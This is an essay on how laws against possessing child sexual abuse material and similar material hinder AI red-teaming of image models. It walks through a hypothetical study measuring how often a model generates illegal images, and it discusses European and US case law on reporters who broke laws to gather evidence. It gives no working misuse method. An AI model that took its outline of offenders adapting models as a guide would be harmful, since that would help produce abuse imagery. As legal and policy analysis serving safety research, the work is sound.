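# Legal limits on possessing dangerous AI material and their effect on safety research

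## What these laws forbid and where they interrupt research

A possession offence is a crime committed by having something, without any need to use or share it. Familiar examples involve drugs and weapons, but many countries also ban possession of certain information, such as sexual images of children, terrorist manuals and some state secrets. Legislators wrote most of these laws with offenders and spies in mind, but the laws now also apply to AI safety researchers, because AI models can produce forbidden material on request and researchers usually find out what a model will produce by asking it for the material.

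Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or produce what it should refuse. The term comes from computer security, where a red team was a group with permission to imitate an attacker (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). In AI, it also covers outsiders who test released systems, sometimes without anyone's permission. Much of the legal trouble comes from this lack of permission.

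### The material and the forbidden acts

The strictest rules concern child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. In many legal systems the term includes realistic AI-made images, even if they show no real child. The law in England and Wales covers such images as "pseudo-photographs" under an Act of 1978, and an Act of 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and other images that nobody would take for a photograph. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists five acts that a criminal law in this field may punish: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, making or providing a tool that produces it, and making or providing materials that teach others how. England and Wales have legislated on all five. American federal law covers the images but leaves tools and teaching materials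 to the states, a few of which have begun to act.

Researchers run into these laws with three kinds of material: model outputs, datasets and misuse techniques. A model output might be a realistic abuse image that an image generator makes from a typed request. Datasets are a problem because developers train image models on huge collections copied from the web, and some collections behind popular models contained CSAM, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). A misuse technique might be a written guide to adapting an image model so that it makes abuse images. In England and Wales, possessing such a guide can itself be a crime, under what lawyers call the "paedophile manual" offence. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* lists an amendment that widens this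 offence.

### One study in five steps

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often an open image model produces illegal images. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The team has to obtain the model, send it a large set of requests, count the illegal images it generates, keep the evidence, let others verify it, and publish the rate.

Downloading a general-purpose model carries the least legal risk, though more than it appears to. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a ban on tools, not yet in force by August 2026, that would make it an offence to possess a thing "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service or information in electronic form. A general image model is generally not made for that purpose, but offenders often adapt such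 models with small add-on files, which they can train on a few images with consumer hardware and share separately. A team studying how the model behaves in offenders' hands would need those files, and possessing them would be an offence under the ban.

Whether a model's weights could count as images is also unsettled. Guidance from the US Department of Justice treats data that a person can convert into a visual image as equivalent to the image, which stops offenders from escaping the law by compressing their files. Mai and colleagues doubt that this principle extends easily to weights. A compressed file corresponds to one picture, whereas weights hold a function learned from the whole training set, so the argument depends on whether anyone can recover a particular picture from them. One extraction study they cite found only 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images.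 This suggests that recovery is rare, but the result concerns base models, and nobody has studied the add-on files as systematically.

Two other kinds of rule can interrupt research at this first step, depending on what is being studied. Bans on breaking digital locks forbid bypassing technical barriers that control access to a protected work or system, so they mainly affect research on models that a company keeps behind its own interface, rather than open models. Secrecy classification, which governments use for some data on nuclear weapons, restricts who may receive the information. A team auditing a dataset has a possession problem as soon as the download finishes, before it has tested anything.

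The image study meets a legal obstacle at the second step, generating, because the law of England and Wales punishes creating the images, as does American federal law within limits set by the courts. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a supporter of a new testing power telling the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing". Creating such images is part of the study's design rather than an occasional accident, so under English law the number the team wants is in effect a count of its own offences. The testers incriminate themselves only if the model produces the images, and the models that do so are the ones that most need reporting.

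Scientists ordinarily keep their raw data so that they can answer later challenges, but in this research the raw data are the images, so possession offences apply for as long as the files exist. Retention limits, which restrict how long or in what form a person may keep material that arrived lawfully, can also apply. The 2026 Act includes one in its tool ban. A person who received a generator without asking for it has a defence only if he "did not keep it for an unreasonable time". An auditor who comes across an illegal image and promptly deletes it may be legally safe, but may also have destroyed the evidence for the finding.

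Instead of the image, the team could keep a hash, a short code computed from a file that lets a computer recognise a known image without anyone viewing or holding it. Some hashes, called perceptual hashes, also match images that look alike. Hashes work well for dataset audits because police and hotlines have already classified the images on their lists. They are much less useful for the image study, because a newly generated image is not on any list, and a sceptical reader can't tell from its hash whether it was illegal or only unpleasant.

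Verification, the fourth step, can expose reviewers to these laws too. If the team sends its images to a reviewer, the team distributes them and the reviewer possesses them. If the reviewer repeats the experiment instead, the reviewer creates new ones. Mai and colleagues leave open the question of how anyone could verify a report of this kind without generating illegal content. In computer security, a researcher privately notifies the maker of a flawed product and delays publication until there is a fix. Mai and colleagues find that this practice transfers badly to AI misuse. No coordinating body exists to receive the reports, and some of the services that researchers would have to notify profit from the capability being reported, so a warning would help them hide it.

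The fifth step is publication. The team can lawfully publish the rate itself, because no image offence covers a sentence stating that a model produced illegal pictures in a certain share of attempts. A detailed account of which requests and settings worked is riskier, because it could begin to resemble the kind of guide that the manual offence covers. Releasing a modified model with the paper creates a further liability in some countries. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and Wölfel, 2026) concludes that, under German law, generating CSAM may have criminal consequences for those responsible for the model, including researchers, as well as for the user. Goger works at Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime.

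None of the image offences requires researchers to get official approval before publishing a paper, so they are not prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it is made. Secrecy classification can act as a prior restraint, since a person who received the data lawfully may still need clearance to publish anything about it. CSAM law leaves publication of the findings open but prohibits earlier steps in the research, such as possessing the images.

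### When a limit amounts to a ban on publishing

A limit on obtaining, keeping or generating dangerous material is an indirect ban on publishing a finding if publication is lawful but nobody can establish the finding without doing what the law forbids. Whether a law has this effect depends on the finding, since the same statute may block one result and not a closely related one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether CSAM law "bans research" in general.

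Researchers may still be able to establish the finding with other evidence. The main candidate is a proxy test, in which they lawfully test a model on a harmless stand-in and infer how it would behave on the forbidden material. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, a team with university members, did roughly this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). To study whether removing pictures of children from the training data stops a model from making abuse images, they used eyeglasses in place of nudity. Kale and colleagues report that models could still generate children wearing glasses after 94% of the child images were removed.

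That is good evidence that a model can combine two ideas even when its developer has filtered out most examples of one of them. But the imaginary team still cannot estimate how often a model will produce an illegal image. How often it draws glasses on request is a poor guide, especially if the developer has trained it to refuse requests for illegal images. Mai and colleagues add that a proxy may mislead because the model may represent the real material differently, and because offenders may adapt models in ways that the proxy does not imitate. So the imaginary study mostly could not go ahead on this first question, although the published one could.

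When research requires a forbidden step, whether it can proceed depends on who may get permission and on what grounds. Permission to hold material and permission to test with it can belong to different people. In the American system that Kale and colleagues describe, AI developers may use hashes of known abuse images but generally may not see the images. Reporting hotlines, which receive complaints about such images, may hold them but may not test whether a model can generate new ones. Police may do both but often lack the money or technical skill. The scheme does not list universities as a separate group, which presumably leaves academic testers with the same rights as the general public, who may not have the images or hashes or generate new images.

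The grounds for granting access matter as much as who receives it. A government may admit people because they hold a certain office, passed a security check, or submitted a proposal an official liked. Kale and colleagues observe that even government secrets have clearance levels through which a person can qualify for access, while CSAM has nothing equivalent. If access depends on an official's view of the research's likely result, the permission starts to work like a licence to publish.

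It also matters whether an authorized tester may publish. If she must keep her findings confidential, the state and the developer may well act on them, and children may be safer as a result. But nobody else can check the work or learn that the model failed.

### Who bears the risk before the work starts

Laws that allow testing do so in different ways, though people often call all of these "exemptions". They differ in what researchers can know about their legal position when the work begins.

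A safe harbour is a legal protection for anyone who meets stated conditions, with no individual permission needed. The tool ban in the 2026 Act contains one for internet companies. A provider that stores a file for a user commits no offence if it did not know the file was an abuse-image generator and promptly removed it on finding out. The company can read the conditions in advance and plan to meet them. The remaining risk is a dispute over whether it did.

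The same Act lets a minister authorise people to test whether technology can create prohibited material, but this power had produced no working scheme by the time Mai and colleagues wrote. Only people the state has named in advance may do this testing, and they avoid the criminal risk if they keep to the conditions. Others must wait for authorisation or are refused it, while the model stays in use.

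A defence raised at trial puts the whole risk on the researcher. The Act allows a person charged under the tool ban to prove that he acted for the prevention, detection or investigation of crime. A university team might well persuade a jury of that. It would find out only after a charge, however, and with the burden of proof on its own side. (In drafting terms the minister's power also works by creating a "defence", so the label in the statute is a poor guide. What counts is whether the tester obtains the protection before starting or argues for it afterwards.)

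Longpre et al. draw on informal talks among colleagues, not a survey, to suggest that researchers respond to this sort of uncertainty by picking milder topics, preferring text to images, and sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. They proposed that AI companies grant a safe harbour protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. This would help with a company's terms of service, but a company cannot waive the criminal law, so the safe harbour would not protect a team generating illegal images from prosecution.

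In late 2026, that team would have had very little legal protection in England. The safe harbour did not cover it because it was not an internet provider, and the minister's scheme had not yet opened. The crime-prevention defence in the 2026 Act applies only to charges about the tool. For charges about the pictures, the team would have had to rely on whatever defences exist for the older image offences. Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in the United States.

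## Whether a ban on acquiring is also a ban on publishing

A researcher who may publish a result, but may not run the experiment behind it, can argue that the law has in effect banned the result. The argument has four steps:

1. Publishing a finding responsibly requires evidence for it.
2. For some findings, getting the evidence requires having or making the dangerous material.
3. The law forbids having or making that material.
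4. So the law forbids anyone to publish those findings responsibly.

Courts have heard versions of this argument since at least the 1960s, mostly from journalists, and have usually rejected it. Their reasons differ, and some apply to AI testing much better than others.

### Testing the steps

Without evidence, a university team could still lawfully publish a guess at how often an image model makes illegal pictures. But the developer could deny it, and readers couldn't tell who was right. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees free expression, protects journalists who try in good faith to provide "accurate and reliable information", as the European Court of Human Rights put it in *Erdtmann v. Germany* (2016). The court also counts obeying the law as part of responsible journalism, and it weighs a breach heavily against the journalist, though not decisively.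 A reporter who has to break the law to be accurate therefore can't meet both standards.

The claim that courts attack most often is that the evidence requires the material. Other evidence is sometimes enough. If the finding is only that a model can produce abuse images, police may already have seized images that offenders made with it. If the finding is a rate, the researcher probably has to run the model and count. But anyone can make the forbidden act indispensable by describing the finding narrowly enough. For example, only an illegal purchase can establish that "a reporter bought an illegal gun in this city on Sunday." A fair test requires asking whether the public needs the finding in that exact form.

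As for the third step, many of these laws have exceptions. If a law exempts approved testers, someone can lawfully establish the finding even if the researcher who wants to publish it can't. That weakens the claim that the law bans the finding, but it also gives the state some control over who can establish it.

Even if all three claims hold in a particular case, defenders of possession laws can reply that everyone remains free to discuss the subject. This is true, and a government that wanted to hide the failings of image models would probably not leave people free to write about them. But freedom to discuss airport security in general is of little use to someone who wants to report that a knife got through a particular checkpoint. The reply shows that the law lets people express opinions, but not that it leaves the facts available to them.

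Defenders also point out that possession laws apply regardless of the message someone wants to publish. The ban on abuse images applies both to a tester who hopes to embarrass a company and to one who hopes to clear it. In an AI test, however, liability depends partly on the result, because testers who get no images have committed no offence unless prosecutors charge an attempt. Gathering evidence that a model produces such images is therefore legally riskier than gathering evidence that it doesn't, even if no legislator intended this.

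The most damaging objection is that the argument would also turn laws against burglary and wiretapping into censorship, because they too are obstacles to learning something. The U.S. Supreme Court gives a similar example in *Zemel v. Rusk*, a 1965 decision on travel to Cuba. Keeping a citizen out of the White House reduces what he can learn about how the country is run, but he has no constitutional right to walk in. So the fourth step doesn't follow as stated. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that such a law burdens speech. That burden can be close to nothing or can amount to losing the finding altogether, and the state should have to justify the larger ones.

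### Four people who broke the law to show something

Red-teaming closely resembles what European media lawyers call "check it out" journalism. *European Court upholds criminal conviction for purchasing illegal firearm*, a commentary on one such case, describes this as testing whether a law or procedure works by trying to get round it.

Boris Erdtmann, a German television journalist, did this with airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He hid a taped butterfly knife in a spectacle case in his camera bag, carried it through the checks at four German airports, and boarded four flights with it. The private channel Pro7 broadcast his film, with hidden-camera footage of the checks, and it later served as training material for security staff. Prosecutors offered to drop the case if he paid €2,000 to charity. He refused, and a court fined him €750. A higher court then reduced this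 to a warning with the fine deferred, the mildest sanction in German criminal law.

That higher court upheld the conviction because Erdtmann had done more than his story required. He could have disposed of the knife after security and before boarding, and the film would still have shown that the checks failed. The European Court of Human Rights mentioned this when it rejected his complaint by a majority. The argument is convincing about the evidence, since the flights added nothing to the finding, but weaker about the law. The statute also banned weapons in the non-public areas of airports, so he may already have broken it by carrying the knife past the checkpoint. The interior ministry could grant exemptions, and the existing ones covered people "specially accredited for real-life tests". The reasoning reported in the decision doesn't address whether a journalist could have obtained that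 accreditation.

The Swedish case was harder to decide. After a series of shootings in Malmö in 2010, the tabloid *Expressen* decided to find out how easy it was to buy a gun there. The three journalists involved were the editor-in-chief Thomas Mattsson, the news editor Andreas Johansson and the reporter Diamant Salihu (Voorhoof and Simons, 2016, in *Case Law, Strasbourg*). They agreed in advance to buy no ammunition, to hand the gun to the police as soon as possible, and to publish whatever happened. Salihu bought a gun on the evening of 24 October, drove about 25 minutes to his hotel with it, and rang the police, who collected it about half an hour later. The story ran the next day across two pages, with a large photograph of the gun.

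Swedish law discouraged prosecution of people who voluntarily hand in weapons, unless the public interest required it. A senior prosecutor decided that it did, partly to get a ruling. The trial court gave all three journalists suspended sentences and fines. Sweden's Supreme Court later dropped the suspended sentences but raised the fines, to about €8,400 for the editor-in-chief, €5,700 for the news editor and €4,400 for the reporter. It accepted that the availability of guns was a matter of public interest, but thought the newspaper could have illustrated this by other means. The appeal court had said that the investigation achieved its purpose once Salihu was offered a gun. In *Salihu and Others v. Sweden* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights endorsed the Supreme Court's conclusion and unanimously rejected the complaint.

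This is less persuasive than the reasoning about the knife. An offer shows only that somebody claims to have a gun for sale, and the seller might be a fraud or a police officer, so completing the purchase did add evidence. The courts may have been right that the extra certainty wasn't worth an illegal gun sale, but that is a judgment about value, and they presented it partly as a judgment about what the story needed. Reporters Without Borders' *Sweden* (2012), a statement issued on the day of the original convictions, expressed dismay at them. The same problem of proof would arise with an AI model, because a model's written promise to produce an image is poor evidence that it can.

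In both cases the European judges agreed that the convictions interfered with freedom of expression, even though prosecutors had charged nobody with publishing. It was enough that the journalists had committed the acts while preparing a report. Under Article 10 the state then has to show that the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim such as public safety, and was "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it met a pressing social need in a proportionate way. National courts get some leeway in judging necessity, known as the margin of appreciation, and the journalists lost on this point. They had broken an ordinary law that bound everyone, the courts found that they must or could have known their acts were illegal, other evidence was supposedly available, and the penalties were too light to deter the press.

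Some judges on the same court would require more of the state. Judge Spano and three colleagues dissented in *Case of Pentikäinen v. Finland* (2015), which concerned a Finnish journalist whom police had detained at a demonstration. Spano wrote that the state must show a pressing need at every stage at which it impedes the press. Under that test, Sweden would presumably have had to explain why a conviction was still needed once the police had the gun. The majority view, which governs, lets national courts consider the episode as a whole.

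Ulla Karttunen, a Finnish artist, is the only one of the four whose work the authorities stopped. In February 2008 she showed an installation in a Helsinki gallery to protest how easily people could find child pornography. It included hundreds of sexual photographs of teenage girls or very young women, which she had downloaded from free websites. The police seized the pictures and closed the exhibition on the day it opened to the public. A court convicted her of possessing and distributing the images and ordered them confiscated, but imposed no penalty because it accepted her intentions.

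Karttunen argued that an artist deserved the same justification as a journalist or a scientist. The Finnish appeal court answered that the children's privacy came first, even if nobody knew who they were and other people could get the same pictures elsewhere. In *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected her complaint without considering whether she could have made her point in another way. The court relied on the protection of children and on morals, and treated the absence of a penalty as a sign that the Finnish courts had taken her motives into account. Strasbourg Observers (2011), a blog about the court, described it as the first time the court had considered criminal bans on child pornography alongside freedom of expression. The ruling left her free to write about what she had found but not to display the pictures, which a researcher who reports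 only a number would not need to do.

The American case ended in prison for Lawrence Matthews, a Washington radio journalist with more than 25 years' experience. In 1995 he made a three-part series about child pornography on the internet and told the FBI about some of what he had found. The following year, as a freelancer, he exchanged such images online, and the FBI documented about 160 that he had sent or received. He said he was researching another story, partly about how the police investigated these crimes, and that traders would talk only to people who sent pictures. The agents who searched his home found no notes on the subject. Prosecutors charged him with 15 counts, and the trial judge ruled that the jury could not hear about his journalistic purpose. He then pleaded guilty to two counts so he could appeal that ruling. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *First Amendment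 defense disallowed in porn case* (2000) gives his sentence as 18 months, which he began serving after his appeals failed.

In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighbouring states, held that the First Amendment gave Matthews no defence. The judge who sentenced him didn't believe that journalism was his only motive, but the appeal court assumed he was telling the truth when it decided the legal question, so the ruling covers honest researchers too. The court relied on *New York v. Ferber*, a 1982 Supreme Court ruling that child pornography isn't protected speech because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. A reporter's good purpose doesn't reduce that harm. The court left room for a defence only where the pictures don't threaten such harm, and gave medical textbooks as a possible example.

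One of the justices in *Ferber* had suggested that the state could not make it a crime to show such images to scientists studying human behaviour. The Fourth Circuit thought the idea intuitively appealing but could find no decision holding that a good use makes the images legal. Two federal trial courts had been more sympathetic. In 1996, one was willing to let a psychiatrist argue that he possessed the images for research, and in 1992 another had allowed an academic to raise a similar defence. The appeal judges disagreed and noted that Congress had heard evidence that collectors included teachers, psychologists and journalists. They also pointed to a small-town mayor who had sold crack cocaine and said he was running his own undercover investigation. Knowing what he was handling was enough to convict him, as it was for Matthews.

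The judges did not ask whether Matthews could have got his story another way, because in their view even proof that he couldn't would not have changed the outcome. This is the sharpest difference from the European cases, where the courts gave real weight to whether other evidence was available.

No court ordered Matthews not to publish, and *Expressen*'s article and Erdtmann's film were both released. Prosecutors and judges cite facts like these to show that such laws don't restrict publication. But the journalists had to break the law to produce the article and the film in that form. A reporter who obeyed it would have had less to report, and one who dropped the idea would have left no court record, so the cases don't show how many findings these laws prevent.

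### Why American judges disagree about gathering information

American constitutional law has no equivalent of the staged European test. Much depends on whether gathering information counts as speech at all, and the Supreme Court has answered that question differently in different settings.

In *Zemel*, the government refused to validate a citizen's passport for travel to Cuba, where he wanted to learn about conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court called the refusal an "inhibition of action" rather than a restriction on a First Amendment right. The government's reasons concerned foreign policy and applied to all citizens, whatever their opinions. *Resolving Conflict Between the Right to Travel and Implementation of Foreign Policy*, a law journal note on the decision, criticised the court for refusing to recognise even an incidental effect on speech. The court nevertheless used the distinction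 again in *Haig v. Agee*, after the government revoked the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing its agents.

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that reporters had to testify before grand juries about crimes they had seen or heard about. It accepted that newsgathering has some constitutional protection, but said this gives reporters no "license" to "violate valid criminal laws". The Fourth Circuit quoted those words against the press groups supporting Matthews, and also cited a 1991 ruling that laws of general application don't violate the First Amendment merely because they make reporting harder. *Reporters Committee asks high court to review journalist’s conviction*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, presents the opposing argument that some of the best investigative reporting depends on winning the confidence of criminals. The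 Supreme Court declined to hear Matthews's appeal.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court distinguished publishing illegally obtained information from obtaining it illegally. Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, and a radio host who had no part in the recording played the tape on air. The Court protected the broadcast because the call concerned a public issue and the host had done nothing illegal to get the tape, but the state could still punish whoever made the recording. By analogy, a newspaper could probably publish a failure rate sent by an anonymous tester who broke the law to measure it. The newspaper could not safely accept the images that would prove the rate, because they are contraband in a way that a tape of a phone call isn't.

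Ten years later, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. Vermont argued that it was regulating access to a commodity. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and objected that the state had singled out marketers while still letting others, including researchers, get the same records. The ruling helps people who generate data less than its statement about creating information suggests. Vermont objected to a particular use of records that already existed lawfully in private hands, whereas a ban on possessing abuse images forbids everyone to hold them.

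The most useful recent case for researchers is a challenge by People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) to a 2015 North Carolina law. The law let employers sue people who took jobs to record in non-public areas or remove documents, and who then used the results in breach of their duty of loyalty to the employer. Damages could reach $5,000 for each day of violation. PETA challenged the law because it wanted to run undercover investigations. The state cited *Zemel* in its defence and argued that the First Amendment gives nobody a licence to break the law.

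The Fourth Circuit's *PETA v. North Carolina Farm Bureau Federation* (2023) rejects this argument by two votes to one. The majority agreed that a journalist can't plead the First Amendment against a charge of burglary. In its view, this is because burglary laws pass constitutional review, given the strong interest in protecting homes, and the state must still put other laws through that review. North Carolina's law failed, partly because it punished employees for using recordings against their employer but not for using the same footage to help the company.

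The holding is narrow. The majority concluded only that recording in an employer's non-public areas "as part of newsgathering constitutes protected speech", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and declined to say that all recordings are speech. The North Carolina Farm Bureau Federation's petition to the Supreme Court, *PETA v. Stein* (2023), presented the case as one of ordinary trespass and disloyalty under a law that applied to everyone. According to the ABA Journal, the Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2023, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

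The cases are easier to reconcile if we compare what the forbidden act produces and what makes it illegal. Filming inside a slaughterhouse produces the footage that PETA will show, so a ban on filming prevents some of the later publication. Travelling to Cuba produces nothing to publish until the traveller writes about it. North Carolina made liability depend on how the employee used the information, whereas the refusal in *Zemel* did not depend on the traveller's beliefs or associations. Judges are much more suspicious of a law that penalizes communication than of one that targets harm that would occur even if nobody communicated anything. Classifying research would therefore face a harder test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional.

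AI testing does not fit this scheme well. Typing a request and receiving a picture seems more like filming than travelling, because it creates something expressive. But the picture, the part of the tester's work that most resembles speech, is a by-product she does not want to publish. She wants to report the rate at which the model produces such pictures. She may lawfully do so, but measuring the rate depends on conduct, because she has to generate the pictures.

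### What a court would probably ask of an AI researcher

None of these cases involved an AI test, so the following is an inference from the courts' reasoning. In a hypothetical case, prosecutors charge a university researcher who generated illegal images to measure how often a model makes them.

A court applying Article 10 would probably accept that a conviction interfered with her freedom of expression, as it did for a reporter, an editor and an artist. It would then ask whether she could have established the finding another way, and would have to distinguish whether a model can fail from how often it does. One image is enough to show that a model can fail, but measuring how often takes many more. If the true failure rate is 5%, the standard formula for a proportion shows that estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,825 requests (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95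 ÷ 0.01²), which would produce roughly 91 illegal images.

A prosecutor would say that the first image served the public interest and that the other 90 were like Erdtmann's flights. The researcher would answer that a developer who knows only that a model can fail can't compare two versions of it or check whether a fix worked. This seems a better answer than the Swedish journalists had, because the additional images provide information that one image can't. She would still have to explain why a proxy test was not good enough.

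The court would probably also ask whether she had looked for a lawful route. The German judges criticised Erdtmann for not consulting the channel's lawyer, or the police or airport security, even anonymously. A researcher who had taken legal advice, applied for authorisation and found that no working scheme existed would look considerably more responsible. The court would also consider how she handled the images. *Expressen* kept its gun for about an hour before giving it to the police, which counted in its favour, but a researcher who gave up the images that fast would lose her evidence. The Finnish courts' concern for the privacy of recognisable children would carry less weight if the model had invented every child in the pictures.

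If she lost, she could reasonably hope for a light sentence. The European judges have treated light sentences as proof that a law doesn't deter reporting. That is plausible for an editor who has to pay a fine, but much less so for an academic, who might never work again after a conviction for making child abuse images, even if the court imposed no penalty.

An American court would more likely begin with the images themselves. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, a survey of the constitutional law, Pfefferkorn (2024) concludes that Congress may ban a computer-generated image if it depicts an identifiable child, if the model's training data included real abuse images, or if the image is legally obscene. Otherwise the First Amendment probably protects it. Researchers often don't know what a model's training data contained, so the tester might not know in advance whether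 her outputs would be protected.

The reasoning in *Matthews* is much weaker when the children are wholly invented, because it depends on harm to real children. The obscenity test also protects works with serious scientific value, although a court would have to decide whether the "work" was each picture or the whole study. PETA's victory would help her only a little. She could use it to insist that the court review the law instead of presuming it valid, but she could not easily claim that a general ban on abuse images discriminates against her viewpoint. If the court put her images in the same category as Matthews's, the judge would probably exclude evidence of her purpose before trial, so the jury would not learn why she had generated them.

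## What can justify punishing possession

If a possession offence can keep a research finding from the public, the state should be able to explain what harm the offence prevents. This is harder than for theft or assault, because the holder may never have used or shared the material. Governments mostly give five answers: possession feeds a market, each copy injures the person shown, possessing the item is a step towards a serious crime, copies leak, and a holder's intentions are too hard to prove. American courts have tested most of these answers in a line of cases about sexual images that began in 1969 and now includes cases involving AI.

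### From film reels to computer images

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him merely for having them. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which the Supreme Court has defined since 1973 as sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, shows sex in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court nevertheless rejected Georgia's law unanimously, as Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* recounts. Georgia said it was protecting people's minds, but the justices replied that the government had no business dictating which books or films a man may enjoy alone at home. They added that "compelling reasons" might justify bans on possessing other kinds of material. LAW.co's *United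 States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a reprint of the latest ruling in this line of cases, summarises *Stanley* and the three cases that followed.

The Court took a different view of child abuse images in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). New York had convicted a man who sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. The state's highest court threw out the conviction, partly because the law also covered works such as medical books. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect child abuse images, whether or not they are obscene. It reasoned that the images are a lasting record of abuse, that circulating them adds to the child's injury, and that selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children. It called the value of such images "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis". It added that a film-maker who needed such a scene could cast a young-looking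 adult or simulate it, which is much the same idea as a proxy test.

*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court answered that Ohio was trying to protect children rather than the defendant's mind. Ohio hoped to destroy the market for such pictures, and there was evidence that offenders used them to seduce other children. The Ohio statute exempted people who held the material for a proper purpose, including scientists and others doing genuine research. The Court did not say that the Constitution required this exemption, but the leading decision in favour of possession offences did concern a law that included one.

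Congress went further in 1996 and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual situation, including computer-generated images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because *Ferber* and *Osborne* rested on harm to the children in the pictures, and these pictures contained no real children. The Court did not rule on innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual. In 2003 Congress responded with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors seldom used it. Pfefferkorn counted 138 federal decisions citing it in 20 years, against 7,475 for the main child pornography statute.

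### AI images at home

Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such material to a child under 16. They say he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual pictures of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government conceded that the pictures showed no actual child. The case was therefore a clearer test than most federal prosecutions over AI images, which had usually involved altered pictures of real children, as Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* points out.

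In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, held that the 2003 law was unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of the pictures at home. The judges read *Stanley* as protecting possession of obscene material at home, whatever it depicts, and found that in 2002 the Supreme Court had rejected each of the government's reasons for an exception.

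They did so reluctantly. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for new guidance if a suitable case arises, because AI pictures now look like photographs. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) likewise argued in November that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

AI testers gain almost nothing directly from the ruling. The right protects people in their homes, and a university laboratory probably doesn't count as a home. A tester who prompts a model also produces the images, and Anderegg still faces trial for production. A researcher working from home in Wisconsin may therefore have a constitutional right to keep an obscene picture that she had no right to make. The ruling also might not protect a reviewer who receives the pictures. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), another federal appeals court upheld a conviction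 for receiving obscene anime images of children who didn't exist.

### How the arguments apply to a tester

The market argument is that people who keep abuse images create demand, which producers meet by abusing children, so punishing possession reduces abuse. But many collectors pay nothing, and one more free copy of an old picture earns nobody any money. The usual reply is that traders also swap pictures for other pictures. Matthews, the radio journalist, said traders would talk only to people who sent them pictures.

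The Supreme Court found the argument implausible for computer-made images. It reasoned that if fictional pictures satisfied buyers, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children. This assumes that buyers see the two as interchangeable, and some may well pay more for images of real abuse. In the LAW.co text, the concurring judges in *Anderegg* raised the newer possibility that people who build image generators might want real abuse images to train them on. The child-protection group PACT makes the related point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) that AI-generated pictures depend on the images from which the model learned. These are good reasons to police training. But a tester who runs an existing model adds nothing to its training data and pays no abuser, unless she buys models or add-on files from offenders.

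The injury argument concerns the child in the picture. She never agreed to anyone having it, and each new copy may mean another stranger looking at her abuse. A copy in a researcher's encrypted folder can wrong her even if she never learns about it, just as secretly watching someone can wrong her even if she never finds out. Many survivors also know that copies exist without knowing who has them. For pictures of real children, this is the strongest of the five arguments, and a good purpose hardly weakens it. This helps explain how the Fourth Circuit could assume that Matthews was honest and still uphold his conviction.

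The injury argument fails when a picture shows no real person, but a tester may find it hard to know whether that is true of a picture she has generated. Pfefferkorn reports some evidence that offenders have retrained models on photographs of existing victims, so a tester who studies these models may generate a real person's likeness. An unmodified model could also reproduce a picture from its training data, although this seems to be rare.

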